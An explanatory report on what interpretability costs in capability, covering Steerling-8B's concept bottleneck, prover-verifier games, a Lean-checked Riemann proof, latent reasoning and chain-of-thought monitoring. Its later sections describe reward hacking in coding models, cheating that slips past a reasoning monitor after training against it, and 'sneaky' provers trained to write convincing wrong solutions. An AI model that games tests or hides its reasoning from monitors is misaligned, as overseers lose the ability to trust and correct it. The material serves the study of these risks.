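Concepts may also affect how much computation a model needs to run. In the left-to-right fits, for each tenfold increase in computing power, the best model size grows 3.4-fold without concepts and 4.2-fold with them. A larger model needs more computation for every answer. However, the bias in the small models probably affects these growth figures too.

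The concept module takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would take up less than 1% of a much larger model's if the number of concepts stayed the same. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. A million labelled concepts would add about 8 billion parameters at Steerling-8B's width, roughly doubling the model's size, unless they compressed the vectors as they already do for the unlabelled concepts.

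### Comparison with other language models

The gap of about 10% between Steerling-8B and models trained with more computing power is an average over six models of similar size. Those models score 57.8% on average across seven benchmarks, and Steerling-8B scores 51.6%. Two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, score lower than Steerling-8B, and the best, OLMo 2 7B, scores 67.3%.

The gap is larger after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average for five similar models. LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, scores 54.7%.

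Steerling-8B was trained with less computing power than its rivals, and Madsen and colleagues also made mistakes in training it. They blanked out too much of the text in the later stages, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then fell by about a quarter from their peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of the damage. Without the mistakes, the model might have come closer to its rivals, but these scores can't show how much capability it lost by being built on labelled concepts.

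### How much of the prediction passes through labelled concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much the model uses its concepts by adding up the sizes of their contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

For "finch", this is (2 + 5) / 10, or 0.7. The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, and 0.893 after instruction tuning. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a figure of over 84%.

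All these figures count labelled and unlabelled concepts together. "Finch" would still have a share of 0.7 if the unlabelled concepts supplied 7 points and the labelled ones nothing. The high scores therefore show only that the residual is fairly small, and the labelled concepts could contribute most of the total or hardly any of it.

The labelled concepts probably can't carry all the information the model uses to make predictions. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the list mostly describes what passages are about. A concept such as "arithmetic" can make numbers more likely, but it does little to determine whether the answer to a sum is 42 or 43. The information that determines the answer probably has to pass through the unlabelled concepts or the residual. A reader with a perfect account of the labelled concepts might therefore know what an answer is about but not why the model chose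 it.

People can interpret some of the unlabelled concepts after training by looking at the tokens each concept promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spelling, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. The unlabelled concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. The unlabelled concepts may well be easier to understand than ordinary neurons, but nobody chose their meanings in advance, so they aren't part of a fixed human vocabulary.

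#### Removing the residual

Evidence conflicts on what happens without the residual. Guide Labs removed it from the finished Steerling-8B and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its loss was clearly higher throughout training than that of the model with one. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

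A model trained without the residual can adapt to its absence, so it should perform better than a model that has the residual removed after training. The difference in size may explain the conflict, because the concept share tends to rise with computing power. It is also puzzling that Ismail and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with the earlier design, because they describe only labelled and unlabelled concepts feeding the output. They sometimes call the unlabelled part a residual, so it is hard to tell how closely the two designs match.

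Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, which lets unexplained information through, partly because they didn't know how the capability loss from removing it would grow in larger models. Their scaling experiment measures only the loss with the residual in place, which leaves a serious gap in the case for a fixed loss.

Both tests also kept the unlabelled concepts. Neither measured how accurate the model would be if it sent only k to the output, which would be the closest equivalent of a strict bird model. The loss of accuracy would probably be severe, because the vocabulary is mostly topics.

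#### Do larger models use their concepts better?

Madsen and colleagues report that four measures of interpretability improve with computing power: the concept share, how accurately the model detects labelled concepts, how little the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap, and how well each concept's favoured tokens fit its name. All four improved across the small models with concepts, both those that generate text from left to right and those that use diffusion.

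Steerling-8B's average error in detecting concepts is only 0.002, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage typically contained ten, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an average error of about 0.003. Steerling-8B also scores a passage that contains a concept higher than one that doesn't 96.2% of the time, which is better evidence.

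The improvement with scale was sometimes smaller than predicted. The fit on computing power alone predicted a concept share of 0.915 for Steerling-8B, but the share was 0.876 before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning then raised the measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts from 1.5 to 2.9, so the two groups became harder to separate in the version people would normally use. None of the four measures shows whether the labelled share of a prediction grows with scale.

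### Can a person change the output through the concepts?

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the model's last step, where changing a concept's contribution changes the token's score by exactly the same amount. But concepts can still carry information that their labels don't describe. Madsen and colleagues themselves give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

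They tested control by adding a concept's vector to the network's hidden states. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. In the first version of Steerling-8B, steering had no effect for about a third of the concepts, no matter how strongly it was applied. Extra training made steering more effective and barely changed benchmark scores.

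| Method | Concept | Writing quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt (first version) | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering (first version) | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering (after extra training) | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly but makes the writing worse, and its combined score is about the same as for describing the concept in the prompt. Prompting also works on ordinary language models. The advantage of steering here is that a developer can control a concept without relying on the model to follow instructions.

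Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. The model recognised 47 of 132 hazardous cases described by a physician. They then changed the 20 labelled concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Setting those concepts to zero was the most successful simple change, but it corrected only 17 of the 85 missed cases and made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so choosing the relevant concepts gave no benefit.

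This is a warning against assuming that people can correct a model just because its concepts have names, but it is weak evidence about Steerling-8B's concepts. Across the study's 400 cases, the model flagged 35% of the hazardous ones and 30% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them even before any intervention. The original answers also involved random sampling, so some would probably have changed on a second attempt without any intervention. Basu and colleagues call the concept list medical, but it covers subjects of every kind and may lack the distinctions that triage requires.

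Basu and colleagues also argue that the labelled concepts contribute very little, because 99.92% of their activations are below 0.01. This doesn't follow, since a few active concepts could still have a large effect. The remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that the design allows to contribute at once.

### What other designs give up

The earlier *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) used much narrower vocabularies. According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts to suit particular datasets of reviews and news, such as world affairs, sport, business and technology for the news articles. Such a short list may be nearly complete for sorting articles by subject, but it can't supply the details needed to write one. This approach gives up breadth, whereas Steerling-8B covers general text by letting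 information through unlabelled channels.

Gao and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary transformers. Steerling-8B's overhead looks very small by comparison, although the two designs constrain different things. The sparse models have no concept vocabulary, but people can trace how a small one carries out a simple task from start to finish.

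Steerling-8B splits only the result of its 32 layers into concepts, and the layers themselves can still compute in ways that people can't follow. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. When the model adds numbers, the split could show that the concept "arithmetic" raised the score of the answer, but not how the network did the addition. Steerling-8B's small loss of capability is therefore mostly evidence about describing a model's final state in human concepts, and much weaker evidence about how much capability the model would lose if it had to reason in them.

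## What does it cost to make a solver's answers checkable by a weaker verifier?

People can't follow the computation in Steerling-8B's layers, but they may not need to if they only want to know whether an answer is right, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do. However, ordinary training doesn't teach models to write solutions that a weaker model or a person can check. In the best-known experiment that trained a model to do this, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with training for correct answers alone.

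### Playing against an untrusted prover

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful prover that nobody trusts sends messages to a trusted verifier of limited ability. In their game, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for the correct answer and rewards the prover whenever the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. For a question x and a message z, the losses are

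verifier's loss = −ln p(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = −ln p(yes | x, z),

where p is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. If the correct answer is yes, the two losses are identical and the players cooperate. If it is no, they are opponents. The goal is a verifier that is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

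Whether the game leads there depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and the answer to half the questions is yes. If its messages make the verifier 90% sure of the correct answer, the prover's loss is 0.11 on the yes questions and 2.30 on the no questions, or 1.20 on average. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier stays at 50% and the prover's loss is 0.69, so the prover does best by being uninformative.

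If the verifier commits first, the prover can only respond to a fixed checking rule, and the verifier does best with a rule that true claims can pass and false ones can't. Anil and colleagues prove that, if such a rule exists, the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question. Otherwise it could settle on the right answer to that one question and ignore the prover.

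Anil and colleagues tested the game on small problems, such as whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The trained prover sent the location of the plus if there was one, and otherwise that of the most convincing patch. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the verifier still rejected the false claims. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

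### Helpful and sneaky provers

In the grade-school mathematics game that Kirchner and colleagues built, the verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1. They define completeness and soundness as follows:

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover of the same model family, v = 0 if the solution is incorrect.

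A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is bad. Soundness covers only provers of the same family because the question is whether a weaker system can trust a particular kind of stronger system.

One language model plays two prover roles, helpful and sneaky, and its instructions tell it which to play. Training rewards it for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. The theory requires that any solution that fits the role earn more than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, a more convincing one earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first guarantees completeness and soundness, and that the reverse also holds. But the proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions,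 and a real language model can't represent every such function.

The reward that worked best in practice violates the first condition. The verifier's scores can now be any number, and training subtracts the batch's average score from each one. If the result is above zero, the solution gets that number as its reward when it fits the prover's role, and the negative of that number when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. If the first is correct, it gets 2.5. If the second is wrong, it gets −0.5. The last two get −1 even if they are correct, so a wrong solution can get a higher reward than a correct one.

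Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, which would let the verifier sort them without checking any mathematics. A very small model could tell the two roles apart throughout that training, whereas with the preferred reward it no longer could in the last round.

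### One round of training

The problems come with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used a standard set of school problems, added 100,000 synthetic ones, and gave half to the verifier and half to the prover. Each round then has four steps:

1. They collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
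2. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. If it gives a correct solution 2 and an incorrect one 1, its loss is 0.31. If it gives them the opposite scores, its loss is 1.31.
3. A fresh copy of the prover receives problems with a randomly chosen role and writes several solutions to each. Reinforcement learning makes solutions with high rewards more likely.
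4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions join the next verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

The sneaky prover's errors become harder to spot from round to round. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. After three rounds, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

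### The measured legibility tax

According to Kim and Lee, training for correct answers alone gave an accuracy of about 80%, while training with the prover–verifier game gave about 60%. The checkable model made about twice as many mistakes. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training, which would put the starting model's accuracy at roughly 40%.

The more accurate model was much harder to check. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness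 as on those from the starting model. They did about as well on the helpful prover's final solutions as on the starting model's.

The 20-point gap is between two particular training runs, and a developer might be able to give up less accuracy. The run that trained only for correctness could have been stopped earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. Kirchner and colleagues considered this but knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. They also required the prover to find the answer and present it in the same piece of text, which they acknowledge may have made the loss of accuracy look too large.

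Besides lowering accuracy, the method requires more training. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so five rounds take several times as much training as a single run. The method also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems would also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this. Their problems were fairly easy and had standard solutions. The contractors saw only the roughly two thirds of problems on which a prover was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

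The training also produces a model that is good at misleading people. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. This evidence is weak because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over about a month and may have become tired or careless. But training that rewards a prover for mistakes a verifier misses would plausibly also make it harder for people to catch.

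### How weak can the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues measured each verifier's size by the computing power used to pretrain it, as a fraction of the prover's. Their main verifier used a thousandth as much as the prover. Training went similarly with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth as much, but it failed well outside that range.

With a verifier of one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "some useful concepts" and gave 385 dollars as the answer. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the mathematics at all, in which case the prover gains nothing by making its solutions clear.

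Training with a verifier as large as the prover failed in a different way. The prover became accurate, but people found its solutions hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a strong verifier can follow solutions that people can't, so the prover has less pressure to write clearly.

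Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers in three ways. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of them kept working for several rounds against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power. The limits of the range are uncertain because the researchers tuned the mix of training data only for the thousandth-size verifier and reused it for the others. A better mix might have prevented some of the failures.

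### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the two jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee do this with a solver and a translator. They keep the solver fixed while training the translator, which sees both the problem and the solver's work.

This changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. A model can then be perfectly checkable even if it is often wrong, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers. Kim and Lee separately require faithfulness, meaning that the translation gives the same final answer as the solver.

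The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, training rewards it for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In the sneaky role, it must convince the verifier of a wrong answer. In this role its input includes the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the system is complete and sound. A perfect verifier would have zero loss, so the verifier's loss must be zero at any equilibrium. If the verifier gave a wrong solution any credit, the sneaky translator could gain by writing that solution, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. A translator that changed the solver's answer could also gain by changing it back. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and the main practical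 question is whether a small model can come close to one.

The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, as the solver and translator. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
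| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the 34.6-point advantage over the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of translation. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without first working out the answer in a draft, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped training it at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, while the translator had eight rounds.

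#### Are the translations easier to check?

Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples shows that a faithful translation can leave out a necessary step. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. The solver correctly added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126. Someone who checked only the written steps might well find the sneaky version more convincing.

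This is a single example, but the definition of faithfulness allows it, because the translation only has to end with the solver's answer. The rewards don't encourage the translator to expose the solver's mistakes either. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps its answer gets −2 if it is less convincing than average and a smaller penalty if it is more convincing, and the penalty is smallest when it is only slightly more convincing.

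The verifier may also judge a solution by the wrong features. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve models that judge mathematical proofs. The models got better on measures of proof quality, but not at avoiding wrong final answers. The researchers conclude that current models often give high scores for style or procedure instead of valid mathematics. A translator trained against such a verifier could learn to write solutions that look rigorous but are no easier to check.

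Translation therefore probably reduces the loss of accuracy, but it uses more computing power and hasn't been shown to preserve the legibility that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

### Do more accurate models write less checkable reasoning?

There seem to be no larger replications of either mathematics experiment. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) develops several related games and tests them with language models that check computer code. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides the closest evidence from larger models, but it compares 12 existing models and doesn't train any of them to be checkable.

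The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer beginnings of a strong model's correct reasoning and had it finish the problem each time. The strong model's transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all these lengths. The score is low if the strong model skips steps that the weak one can't fill in.

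Roytburg and colleagues report that more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. However, the correlation calculated from only the 12 models' overall rankings is about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The four most accurate models also differed greatly. The last column of the table gives a weak monitor's F1 score (higher is better) at spotting wrong solutions among the models' attempts at difficult mathematics problems.

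| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank (of 12) | Weak monitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.470 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.630 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.846 |

Two of these models are fairly accurate and also among the most helpful to weaker ones, so high accuracy doesn't rule out checkable reasoning. But their reasoning is long, and models with higher transfer utility generally wrote more (a correlation of 0.68). DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and a third model with helpful reasoning averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens per problem, compared with 686 for the most concise model. A developer who wants reasoning that a weaker model can use may therefore have to pay for several times as much text.

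Length doesn't fully explain the differences. On mathematics, transfer utility still predicted how well the monitor avoided false alarms after the researchers controlled for length, at least when they had inserted the errors themselves. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the weak models didn't know enough science to check the reasoning. Writing out every step helps a verifier that can follow arithmetic, but the verifier still needs to know chemistry to judge whether a stated fact about it is true.

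The study doesn't measure a legibility tax directly, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Roytburg and colleagues found that automatic scoring models of the kind used in training scored reasoning with high transfer utility almost no higher than other reasoning. The low transfer scores may therefore mean only that nobody trained these models to help weaker ones. The researchers leave open whether the trade-off would remain after such training, and they didn't test whether reasoning that helps a weak model also helps people.

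### A proof that computers can check and people can't yet follow

In mathematics, the verifier can be a fixed program instead of a language model. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has such a program, called the kernel, which checks every step against the rules of logic. The kernel has no learned preferences for a prover to exploit. Unless it contains a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, so it comes much closer to perfect soundness than any trained verifier.

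On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

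Computers confirmed the proof within about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

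Understanding the proof is taking much longer than confirming that it is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks. He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and derived the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other statements, none of which it proved outright.

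A proof of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's length was unnecessary. The kernel accepts both because it tests only whether each step is valid. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small language model were also easier for people to judge, probably because the small model had learned from human writing. The Riemann proof shows that writing for a verifier doesn't always make solutions easier for people to judge.

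People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they mean. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Most questions don't have a formal statement. For example, no kernel can confirm that a photograph shows a finch, so the evidence has to be judged by a person or a trained model, which has all the weaknesses of the verifiers in the mathematics experiments.

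A formal proof can also be hard to read when people already understand the mathematics. Anthropic describes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines, most of them written by machine and not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. But mathematicians have had a human proof since the 1990s, so they can learn why the theorem is true without reading the code. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have to extract the ideas from the Lean proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years, in a post that Torres summarises.

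## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning in readable words?

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof is valid without any record of how Claude found it. Most tasks have no such checker, so developers also rely on the chain of thought, which they read themselves or give to another model. Unlike a list of bird concepts, a chain of thought usually improves the answers, and developers train models to write out their steps because this helps with harder problems. Readable reasoning therefore limits capability only in comparison with methods that might work better. One alternative is for the model to carry out the steps in its internal numbers without writing them down. Another is to keep the written reasoning but train the model directly on the content of that text.

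### One token at a time

A language model runs through its layers once for each token, adds that token to the text, and starts again from the first layer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass, so they write down intermediate results and use them as input, much as people jot down their working.

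Choosing a token discards most of what the pass produced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the loss, because many of those bits are redundant and later passes can use some of the numbers computed at earlier tokens. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so a result that first appears in the last layer can reach the first layer of a later pass only as a written token.

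Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each step takes one layer and needs the result of the step before it. A model with 32 layers can do 32 steps per pass, so it needs four passes and has to write down an intermediate result at least three times. Anyone reading the text can see those results. This supports Emmons and colleagues' argument that a model needs its written steps on hard enough tasks.

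Reasoning in words also makes a model choose early. If two routes through a maze look equally promising, the model has to write about one of them first, whereas a hidden state could in principle represent both at once.

### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers. Normally, a model looks up a list of numbers for the token it has just chosen and uses that list as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used the last layer's output (the hidden state) as the next input instead, so the model didn't have to choose a token. They started from written solutions and replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages, until only the answer remained in words.

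The table gives their results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The logic puzzles require searching through a web of invented facts. Length counts written tokens and latent steps together, so it roughly measures how much computation the model uses.

| Training | School mathematics | Length | Logic puzzles | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 25 | 77.5% | 49 |
| Latent steps | 34.1% | 8 | 97.0% | 14 |
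| Written steps gradually removed, nothing in their place | 30.0% | 2 | 98.2% | 8 |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 2 | 76.7% | 8 |

On mathematics, latent steps gave two thirds of the benefit of written ones at a third of the length. The two versions didn't use equal computing power, so some of the 9-point gap may come from the latent version's fewer steps. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. However, the model with all its written steps removed did just as well, so the improvement probably came from the gradual training, not the latent steps.

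Another method, recurrent depth, repeats some of the layers before the model writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters that works as follows:

1. Two layers turn the text into a hidden state.
2. A block of four layers turns that state into a new one of the same size.
3. The same block runs again on its own output, together with the result of the first step, as many times as the user chooses.
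4. Two final layers turn the last state into token scores.

With 32 repetitions, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers. The 100-step calculation would fit in a single pass, and none of its intermediate results would have to appear in the text.

Geiping and colleagues' model got better at reasoning tasks as the number of repetitions grew, up to the point where it used as much computation per token as a 50-billion-parameter model, though it wasn't necessarily as accurate as a model of that size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But the larger looped model runs its layers four times, which takes about as much computation as running a 10-billion-parameter model once. On those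 figures, recurrent depth saves a lot of memory but much less computation.

None of these experiments compares latent and written reasoning in a large model with equal computing power. They show that latent reasoning works, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy developers currently give up by having models reason in words.

Feeding the hidden state back replaces the written steps, while a model with recurrent depth can still write a full chain of thought. Recurrent depth changes how much the model can compute between one word and the next. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers the worry that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a step towards opaque reasoning, and a commitment from the company's chief scientist to keep its chain of thought interpretable. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden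 Reasoning*, questions whether recurrent depth has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

Letting a model compute more between words may matter even if the model hides nothing, because it then has less need to write its steps down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architecture changes and better pretraining improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

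### What a developer gives up by leaving the text alone

Many developers use a monitor, a second model that reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Researchers at OpenAI have used "monitorability tax" for two different downsides of preserving monitorability.

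The phrase first referred to the performance a developer forgoes by not training on the reasoning text. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied models that repair computer code. Training rewarded these models when the code passed a set of tests, and they sometimes passed without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. During the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, two such hacks spread to nearly every task. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, detected 95% of them when given the chain of thought and the actions, and 60% when given only the actions.

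A monitor that detects cheating this well could also be used to train a model not to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, on tasks where they could automatically detect the most common form of cheating. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests, and another for passing them without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning.

The second version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor caught almost none of this cheating, though it had caught nearly all of the first version's by halfway through training. Without the automatic check, a developer would have seen a model that solved more problems and appeared to have stopped cheating.

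A developer who leaves the reasoning alone gives up the extra genuine solutions, but the model's cheating is visible and may be possible to fix at its source. Baker and colleagues recommend accepting this tradeoff.

Baker and colleagues also considered ways to avoid this. Early in training, the monitored version solved more problems than the unmonitored one and cheated no more, so a developer could stop training at that point. However, they knew when the cheating started to slip past the monitor only because their tasks had an independent measure of cheating, and most real tasks don't.

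Another option is to keep the monitor out of training and use it afterwards to reject suspicious solutions. The researchers let each model try up to 32 times to produce a solution the monitor would accept. By the middle of training, the version trained only on the tests often used all 32 attempts without success. This approach protects the reasoning text, but it can multiply the computing power needed for an answer and still leave the user without one.

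Developers can meet some of their goals without training on the reasoning text. For example, a company that wants to show users the reasoning may need it to follow the same content rules as the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write a summary for users, leaving the original reasoning unchanged. This resembles Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrites a solution without changing the solver. A substitute is harder to find when the aim is to save money. Written tokens are expensive, so developers have an incentive to shorten the reasoning, which leaves a monitor less text to examine.

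### Running a smaller model for longer

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used the phrase to mean the extra computing power needed to run a smaller model for longer. A large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A small model may reach the same answers by writing more steps, which a monitor can read.

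To test this, OpenAI pretrained models using amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before answering. They measured capability as the average score on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. They measured monitorability with 13 evaluations, which test, for example, whether a monitor can tell that a hint changed the model's answer.

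A small model at high reasoning effort could match the capability of a large one at low effort. The small model was easier to monitor, but it took more computing power to run.

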